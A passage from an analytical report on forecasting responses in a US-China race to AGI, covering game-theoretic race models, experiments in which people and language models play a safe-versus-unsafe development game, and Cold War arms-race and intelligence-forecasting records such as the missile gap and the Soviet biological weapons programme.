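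Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but in the model this would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. Findings that stayed in America would not help a Chinese developer, for example. Even full openness would not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

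Monitoring has a stronger effect in a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where stopping is irreversible. The model assumes that danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If firms in the model see each other's stops immediately and know each other to be rational, they will go at least as far as a monopolist would. In that case, they will also go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop and leave it with a lead.

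Beyond the ceiling, a rational firm that learns its rival has stopped will stop at once. The model with reversible speeds cannot give such a definite conditional forecast in its middle region. It remains open whether either firm will stop first. If firms are slow to learn of a stop, the first to stop loses ground while its rival keeps racing, so each would prefer to stop second. If they are slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one illustration, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this high only because racing in the illustration is extremely dangerous, with about a 63 percent chance of disaster per unit of time.

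Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. Suppose news takes 2 units of time on average and the other values stay the same. By their formulas, if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, both race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium for two rational firms, although there is still some chance that they do so.

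Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. If each firm thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of being rational, an average delay of 2 units allows either stopping or endless racing. Cutting the delay to 1.25 leaves only the race, because each firm then loses so little by waiting to see whether its rival stops that neither will stop first. Below about 0.83 units, the rival responds to a stop so quickly that a firm does better by stopping first, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

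### Deploying first, sabotage and sharing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the end of the race, when each country decides whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*, and AGI is safe with probability *π*. A safe AGI is worth *V* to the country that deploys first (the leader). If AGI is unsafe, each country loses *D*, no matter which one deployed it. If the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI, the leader's expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

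Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. Leading beats following once *V* passes 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* passes 35. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because a country in that region deploys even though it expects a loss. If *D* doubles to 200, the region runs from 10 to 60. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to go first. With *D* at 100, if it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, leading is worth another 10.

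The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. At a *V* of 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, but if neither deploys, neither loses anything. So a country that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, at least until *V* passed 35. On this reading, the suicide region is a coordination game, and Tan gets a single forecast from it by assuming the rival will accelerate. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. That is a reasonable description of 2026, but it assumes the rival's response, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

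In other models, countries can attack each other's projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium between the United States and China in a one-shot game, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game worsens the rivalry in Root's analysis, whereas it makes restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model. But Root also finds that accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

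Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives sabotage the opposite role. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation. The threat gives each country a reason to slow down only if it expects that slowing down will prevent sabotage, which is not the case in Root's one-shot game.

A leader might instead compensate a laggard for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) analyses a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. If either side breaks the pact, both return to what they would have done without it. Sharing technology can work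 where paying money fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. If the leader paid money instead, it would pull further ahead until it had no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

In one numerical example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. At three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race. For some values, the pact can hold even if one side cannot observe whether the other is complying.

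The table compares what the models imply about a rival's slowdown. The entries for the two sabotage models are inferences, since neither treats a slowdown as a separate move.

| Model | Response to a rival's slowdown |
|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated game | Keep to the baseline if both expect restraint; accelerate if both expect a race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, reversible speeds | Catch up if behind; then race at low risk, race or pace at middling risk, pace at high risk |
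| Fudenberg and Koh, irreversible stopping | Beyond the ceiling, stop on learning that the rival has stopped |
| Tan | Deploy first once AGI is valuable enough |
| Root, one-shot game | Sabotage the rival anyway |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Refrain from sabotage while the rival holds back |
| Stafford and Trager | If the laggard stops, continue research and share older discoveries; without a pact, share nothing |

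Much of the disagreement arises because the models allow different moves. Before predicting how China would respond to an American slowdown, a forecaster should therefore specify whether the United States could reverse the slowdown, whether China could see it, and what else the United States would offer or threaten.

### What could select an equilibrium

A forecaster can make some progress by asking how confident a country must be in its rival before restraint becomes its better choice. In the RAND coordination game, the required probability that the rival will hold back is

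*q* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

With the earlier numbers, the numerator is 16, so a country needs to be 80 percent confident if *c* is 20, 50 percent if *c* is 32 and 10 percent if *c* is 160. One selection rule, risk dominance, picks the equilibrium that players would choose if each thought its rival equally likely to race or show restraint. It predicts racing when *c* is below 32 and restraint when *c* is above 32, but the payoffs don't guarantee that real governments will follow this rule.

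A country needs less confidence in its rival's response if it can test the rival without losing much. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with reversible speeds, the leader's payoff is about 0.370 if it slows and the follower paces, 0.340 if it slows and the follower races, and 0.345 if it races at once. It should slow if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace. It soon learns what the follower will do, and it loses only a small lead if it guessed wrong. A leader that could lose more would need a higher probability before slowing.

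Talking might raise a rival's confidence, but none of these models includes communication between the players. A promise of restraint is also weak evidence by itself, because even a country that intends to accelerate would want its rival to believe it. When *c* is 20, such a country gets 56 if its rival holds back and 40 if its rival accelerates. Diplomats can do more by agreeing on what counts as slowing down, which makes both sides less likely to misread each other.

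Unlike talk, verification already appears in some of the equations, as the lag *L* or the speed at which news arrives. It can make restraint possible where it was not, but it does not always lead rivals to choose restraint. Abraham and colleagues add that countries need common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each must know them, know that the other knows them, and so on.

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a choice that stands out so clearly that each player expects the other to pick it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have an obvious focal point, a safety threshold that both can see, but real safety research has no such threshold. Two governments that both wanted AI development to keep pace with safety research could choose different speeds, and each might think the other was cheating. A complete halt would be easier to recognise than half speed, though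 it would mean giving up more.

Precedent can create a focal point. Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They count nine nuclear-armed states, although about 40 states could build the weapons. Several of the countries that insisted on the exchange were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, which fits the model's prediction that a leader bargains with a laggard close enough to threaten it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because alliances also discouraged proliferation, one historian denies that the treaty was such a bargain, and some research links civilian nuclear assistance to more weapons programmes.

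For AI, the most obvious precedent is the race itself. If each side expects the other to keep racing, that expectation can keep them both racing even when they would prefer mutual restraint. A forecast of continued racing based on this precedent may well be right, but it comes from the no-change baseline, not the payoffs.

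## How people and language models play race games

When a forecast of the real race fails, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the payoffs or misjudged how players choose their moves given those payoffs. Experiments can separate these errors because the experimenter sets the payoffs and tells the players what they are.

### An AI race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and gave each a company to run in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, giving an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth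 £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Players also earned points in each round. A Safe move earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe move earned 2.4 and 2, so Unsafe was the better choice in any single round whatever the rival did. At the end, however, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their points from the rounds.

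If the maximum risk is 60 percent and each player either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, a player's expected points are as follows.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This is a coordination game, but the prediction changes once players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In a nine-round race against an always-Safe rival, a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of about 7 percent, so always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium. With all four strategies available and a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent, in equilibrium both players choose Unsafe in every round.

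At 90 percent risk, winning by playing Unsafe is worth so little that a player does better by staying behind. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, opening with Safe and then copying the rival earns about 16.6 points with no setback risk, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start. In the only equilibrium, both players open with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe.

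The main analysis covers 338 people, 44 percent of them South African, and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

A forecaster who predicted equilibrium play would have had an average Brier score of about 0.46 per decision, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time.

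Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found almost no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. That group played Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, which was the direction the revised model had predicted. The players' appetite for risk, measured by their choices among gambles before the race, did not predict how they played in the race.

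The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe as after it had played Safe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will seem to copy each other. For players whose own last move was Safe, the odds ratio is 1.8 in the main model with interactions but 1.3 in a model that gives each pair its own baseline, which is not clearly different from no effect.

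The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, this association was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the regression without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister any of the analyses of rivals' moves and race position, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

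### Players who think a few steps ahead

Equilibrium assumes that each player predicts the other correctly and responds perfectly. Behavioural game theorists have relaxed both assumptions.

Level-k models limit how many steps ahead people reason. In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37.

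The cognitive hierarchy model is similar, except that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Quantal response models instead assume that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. If accelerating is worth *d* more than holding back, a player accelerates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*λd*)),

where *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the better option.

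The RAND coordination game with a shared cost of 20 shows how these models differ from Nash equilibrium. These are one country's payoffs.

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 24 |
| **Accelerates** | 56 | 40 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, but level-k reasoning predicts a race. A level-1 country assumes its rival is equally likely to stay at the baseline or accelerate. It expects a payoff of 42 from the baseline and 48 from accelerating, so it accelerates. A level-2 country expects a level-1 rival to accelerate and does the same, as do countries at every higher level. When the shared cost exceeds 32, level-k reasoning predicts restraint instead, as does risk dominance.

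In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone above level 0 also accelerates, as do half of the level-0 players, so the forecast depends on the share of players at level 0. If people reason 1.5 steps ahead on average, as the model's inventors suggested, and the levels follow the usual Poisson distribution, 89 percent of players accelerate. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, estimated an average of only 0.51 to 0.59 steps. With an average of 0.55, the forecast is 71 percent.

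In the quantal response model, here with *λ* = 0.1, each player now allows for the other's mistakes. If the rival accelerates with probability *q*, accelerating is worth 20*q* − 4 more than holding back. In equilibrium, this advantage makes the player accelerate with the same probability *q*, which is about 75 percent.

All three models give one forecast where Nash equilibrium gave two. But a forecaster still has to know the shared cost, and also needs *λ* or the average number of steps. Researchers estimate these parameters from many choices by similar people, and nobody has such data for governments deciding whether to race to AGI. Quantal response has an advantage when payoffs are uncertain, because its forecast moves gradually towards 50 percent as the shared cost approaches 32, whereas the level-1 forecast jumps from racing to restraint.

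### Tests on human data

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten studies, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and tested each model on games that they had not used to fit it. In 82 percent of the games, at least one person made a choice that every Nash equilibrium ruled out, so they had to add random errors to Nash before they could score it. It still predicted worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten datasets. On six, it predicted worse than the best behavioural model even when they chose the equilibrium that best fit the results. The best behavioural model combined limited steps of reasoning with quantal mistakes.

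Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two moves per player, the same size as the RAND game. They scored each model's predictions on a scale from 0 percent for random guessing to 100 percent for a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium reached 24 percent. A model with one step of reasoning, risk aversion and quantal mistakes, meaning that worse moves are less likely, reached 82 percent. The same model reached 97 percent when a neural network adjusted its settings to each game, largely because people make more mistakes in complicated games.

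However, people do think about their rivals. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a neural network that cannot represent strategic reasoning. The network predicted people's choices poorly by itself, but predictions were good when it supplied the level-0 (non-strategic) behaviour for a model of players who reason about each other.

Nash equilibrium can predict people's choices at least as well as some older alternatives. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) instructed the language model GPT-4o to reason at various levels and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched people's choices in an existing game. They then had 4,500 people play 1,500 new games. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's choices as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. This suggests that Nash equilibrium slightly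 outperformed the cognitive hierarchy model, perhaps because many of the games had a dominant strategy. Manning and Horton declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations.

### Language models in the same race

If simulated players can predict people in new games, a forecaster might ask a language model to play the role of Beijing or a rival company. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, with the same minimum of five rounds, 20 percent chance of ending and prize of 100. Each model played against copies of itself.

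| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A forecast from such a simulation would depend heavily on which company's model the forecaster used. Any one model would also make the rival look too predictable. People ranged from almost never playing Unsafe to almost always playing it, while most models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games followed just three.

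Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate of Unsafe play implies it seldom did so at 60 percent either. This is close to the pattern that gives two identical players the highest expected score. If both always play Unsafe, each expects 61 points at 10 percent and 27 at 60 percent, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. Opus 5's pattern matches neither the equilibrium nor human play, and since it played only against itself, we can't infer how it would play against a more aggressive rival.

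A language model can play Unsafe about as often as people do without responding to its rival as they do. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play was within two percentage points of the human average, but the rival's last move accounted for only 7 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48 percent for people. The share was 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which still played Unsafe less than half as often as people did.

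The instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. In the models they tested this way, going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a forecaster tells a model that China's leaders are bold, the model's prediction will mostly reflect that assumption.

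Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model outside the main seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Framing the same game with a different story shifted its choices by as much as 34 points. Larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves are weak evidence that a model has understood the game.

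Other studies find similar rigidity. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that language models use familiar human rules of thumb but adapt them less than people do as a game changes. Teo found that small models' contributions to a common fund stayed flat or rose over repeated rounds, whereas people's fell. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Forecasting whether two countries can escape a race requires a simulation that is accurate for both kinds of game.

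Manning and Horton's approach is more promising, because they tuned their simulated players on human choices and then tested them on new games. But someone forecasting what governments will do has no comparable choices to tune on. Simulated interaction, a forecasting method in which people act out the parties, at least avoids the models' narrow range of behaviour. Anyone who uses language models should run several, vary the wording of the prompts, and be no more confident than the spread of results justifies.

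### Do governments play like students?

The players in the race experiment had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. Governments have staff, months to think, and far more to lose, so they might play closer to equilibrium than people in experiments do.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's data provide some support for this. Nash equilibrium predicted play unusually well in one dataset whose players were fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students, and they suggest that the students' background may be why. But they also cite an experiment in which professional game theorists departed from equilibrium. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people typically reason only one or two steps ahead, even with ample time and writing materials. Managers in real markets are probably a closer comparison to officials than students or game theorists are.

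More skill doesn't necessarily bring a player closer to equilibrium. In the number-guessing contest, someone who expects an average of 37 should pick about 25, and an expert who picks 0 will lose. Picking 0 makes sense only if the expert is confident that everyone else is an expert too. Similarly, Beijing's analysts might solve the RAND game perfectly and still recommend racing because they doubt that Washington will follow its own analysts' advice.

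Governments also face a harder problem than the people in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that people make more mistakes as games get more complex, even when the games have only four outcomes. The AI race has no agreed list of moves, let alone payoffs. Most of these data record people's first attempt at a game, so practice might help. The United States and China have decades of practice dealing with each other on trade and arms control, but they have no practice in a race to AGI.

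Even with better players, the race experiment would be limited because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the RAND game harms both countries. The experiment is good evidence that people don't follow the equilibrium of a race even when they know the payoffs, but it can't show how they would respond to a shared danger.

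## Whether states react to each other's arms programmes

Military arms races are the longest record of governments responding to a rival's technology, and they had far more at stake than a £5 bonus. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began modelling them mathematically around the end of the First World War. In Richardson's model, two countries have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

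d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of a country's own arms holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* are standing grievances, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the burden outweighs the reaction and the first country's arms level settles at (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). When *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 10 and *k* = *l* = 0.5, both countries settle at 20. If *k* and *l* rise to 1.2, *kl* is 1.44, which is greater than *ab*, and both countries' arms grow without limit. Each country then adds 14 per unit of time when both have 20, and 20 per unit of time when both have 50.

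Richardson's equations also predict how a country will respond if its rival holds its arms at a fixed level. If one country in the stable race cuts its arms to 10 and keeps them there, the other cuts its own from 20 to 15. If one country in the runaway race freezes its arms at 50, the other's level off at 70. In the model, then, a rival partly follows a cut, and one side can stop a runaway race by freezing its own arms.

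Richardson described the equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. The countries in them have no payoffs and never look ahead. But a government that calculates its interests might behave the same way. Suppose its loss is (*x* − 0.5*y* − 10)², because too few arms leave it exposed and too many waste money. Its best choice is *x* = 0.5*y* + 10, which is where Richardson's first country would settle in the stable race. Spending figures that fit the equations therefore can't show whether a government is calculating or reacting by habit.

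Scholars who assume that governments are rational expect the reaction to vary. In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, even if nobody wants to attack. Robert Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), treat arms decisions as bargaining moves. A government may build or hold back to influence what its rival does next, although neither sees the other's programme or aims clearly. Charles Glaser argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state seeking only security may do better to hold back, since a build-up could frighten its rival and suggest aggressive aims. If they are right, *k* depends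 on the weapon and on what each government believes about the other, so a value estimated from battleships would be a poor guide to missiles.

### What spending data show

Statistical tests have given Richardson's equations little support. *Arms Race Modeling* applied a statistical test of causality to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms racers, and found that in most pairs neither country's spending depended on the other's.

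Inertia can produce this result even when governments do react. Suppose a rival raises its arms from 20 to 30. With *k* at 0.5, the other country now wants 25 instead of 20, but because of contracts and legislatures it can close only a fifth of the gap each year. After one year it has 21. A forecaster who predicted no change would be wrong by less than 5 percent, even though the country is reacting as Richardson's model predicts. Errors in the figures for a secretive rival's spending could easily hide such a small change.

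Domestic budgets also weaken the link between rivals' arms programmes. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, pointed out that governments have many civilian aims and that parts of every bureaucracy exist to cut spending. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) reported that American spending on strategic forces fell almost exponentially from its plateau of 1956–61, while the Soviet Union went on to overtake the United States in missile numbers. A forecaster who expected American spending to rise with Soviet deployments would have been wrong about the direction, although budgets are an imperfect measure because a missile force costs most while a country is building it.

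*The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys the difficulties of estimating such reactions. If two countries' spending rises together, an analyst may be unable to tell who is reacting to whom, or whether both are reacting to the same crisis. A government that expects its rival to build up may also arm first and look like the instigator. The strength of the reaction may change over time. Finding that two countries' spending is independent is therefore weak evidence that their governments ignore each other, but better evidence that a forecaster gains little by putting a rival's latest budget into a reaction function, a rule that gives one player's action as a function of its rival's.

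### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would deploy. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them.

By August 1960 the agencies still had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets planned to produce ICBMs, so they reasoned partly from Soviet interests. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, published in the State Department's historical series Foreign Relations of the United States, they judged that the Soviets had "strong incentives to build a substantial ICBM force". They also calculated how many missiles Moscow would need to cripple American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the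 assumptions to be useful. The agencies remained divided between three forecasts.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Later American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1963: 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA director) or 700 (Air Force) | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |
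| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers by mid-1963; Air Force dissent of 250 | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |

The agencies corrected their estimates when they positively identified Soviet deployment sites for the first time. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and press ahead with a better design. The Soviets eventually built four launchers for the first model outside the test range.

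The agencies correctly judged that Moscow wanted a large ICBM force, but they did not foresee that it would wait for a better missile. They also misjudged which missiles it wanted first. In 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Wohlstetter found that by 1963 the American underestimate of medium- and intermediate-range launchers roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces Soviet priorities to the German invasion of 1941. Soviet leaders feared a rearmed Germany with nuclear artillery, while Americans feared a surprise nuclear attack like Pearl Harbor. Americans could make the same mistake today if they assume that Beijing's AI policy is mainly about the United States.

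The forecasts also depended on which organisation made them. The Air Force, which had bombers and missiles of its own to fund, gave the highest numbers. The Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find signs of deployment was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. The Army and Navy forecast came closest but was still nearly double the later count.

### The build-up that followed

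American officials overestimated the Soviet ICBM force, then underestimated it for a decade. Wohlstetter compared 51 long-range forecasts that US defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates. The midpoint of the forecast range exceeded the actual number only twice, and the top of the range only nine times.

| | Average midpoint forecast of total, as share of actual | Average midpoint forecast of growth, as share of actual growth |
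|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 91% | Not given |
| Medium bombers | 77% | Not given |

The growth column is the fairer test because it includes only the change beyond what the Soviets had already built or started. By that measure, the ICBM force grew three times as much as forecast. The 51 tests are not independent, because the secretaries were forecasting the same build-up year after year. They therefore had repeated chances to correct the error, but Wohlstetter found no sign that they learned from it.

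The intelligence agencies made a similar mistake. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), they forecast 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969 and saw no sign that the Soviets wanted to match American numbers. The Soviet force had reached 720 by October 1967, according to official American figures.

Wohlstetter blames the error on an American doctrine that a few hundred missiles were enough because they could destroy an enemy's cities. Americans assumed that Soviet planners thought the same way. The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* similarly concludes that analysts failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. In both explanations, Americans misjudged Soviet interests. The leadership's interests may also have changed in 1964, when Khrushchev's colleagues overthrew him and ended his policy of paying for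 missiles by cutting conventional forces.

American errors went in both directions even then. Pavel Podvig concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force of the 1970s could do.

Wohlstetter mainly argued against the action-reaction theory of the arms race, in which the United States invariably overestimates Soviet forces, builds too much in response and so provokes the Soviets to build more. The record of underestimates contradicts the first step. In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), he also disputes the second step, that the United States builds too much in response. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, rejected a large missile defence for American cities because the Soviet missile force was big and could grow further. The larger threat discouraged a response. Richardson's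 equations don't allow for this, because a country in them always builds more, whereas a rational actor may well give up when matching a rival becomes futile.

Restraint did not reliably lead to restraint either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US institute making a policy case on this point, recalls that opponents of missile defence promised that the Soviets would stop deploying more ICBMs if the United States went without it. It argues that American inaction has not led adversaries to hold back and has sometimes spurred them on. Its examples count against a simple reaction rule, but they can't show that restraint made matters worse, because nobody knows how many missiles the Soviets would have built to overcome American defences.

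### Biological weapons after 1972

The closest Cold War parallel to an American pause in AI is President Nixon's decision on 25 November 1969 to end the US biological weapons programme, after which the United States destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. But Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme a few months earlier, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

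Richardson's equations get this case badly wrong, because they predict that the Soviet programme would shrink when the American one disappeared. A simple game does better, because cheating was Moscow's dominant strategy if it valued the weapons and was unlikely to be caught. The convention provided for no inspections. According to Cross (2021), American officials doubted that Moscow would accept them, and the US negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". But a forecaster who thought that Moscow, like Washington, could do without the weapons would have predicted compliance.

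It is hard to establish why Moscow wanted biological weapons, because the papers on the original decision remain secret. Much of the evidence points to the interests of groups within the Soviet state. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that scientists played "the military card" to get support for genetic engineering. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and officials of the commission that ran military industry. A unitary-actor model would miss a policy that served such a group better than it served the country.

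Mistaken beliefs may have contributed to the Soviet decision. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this did not affect the decision. His book with Zilinskas is less definite and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Either way, the United States could not count on the Soviets to believe in a pause they could not verify.

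### Forecasts that held up

The same agencies also made good forecasts by reasoning from Soviet interests. In September 1961 they still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. They combined this belief with evidence about construction sites and building times to forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, which proved about right. Their view of Soviet interests had hardly changed since the year before, so most of the improvement must have come from seeing what the Soviets were building.

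In December 1960 the agencies judged that neither superpower thought it rational to start a general war deliberately, and that Soviet leaders would pursue their aims with some caution. No general war followed, but the forecast deserves only modest credit because assuming that peace would continue would have been equally accurate.

The doubts about on-site inspection were more impressive. Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention only after the provision for inspections was dropped. In 1992 Russia promised access to its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main sites were still off limits in 2014. Reasoning from Moscow's interests predicted what it would refuse better than it predicted how many weapons Moscow would build or when.

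### Rivals who mislead, and the comparison with AI

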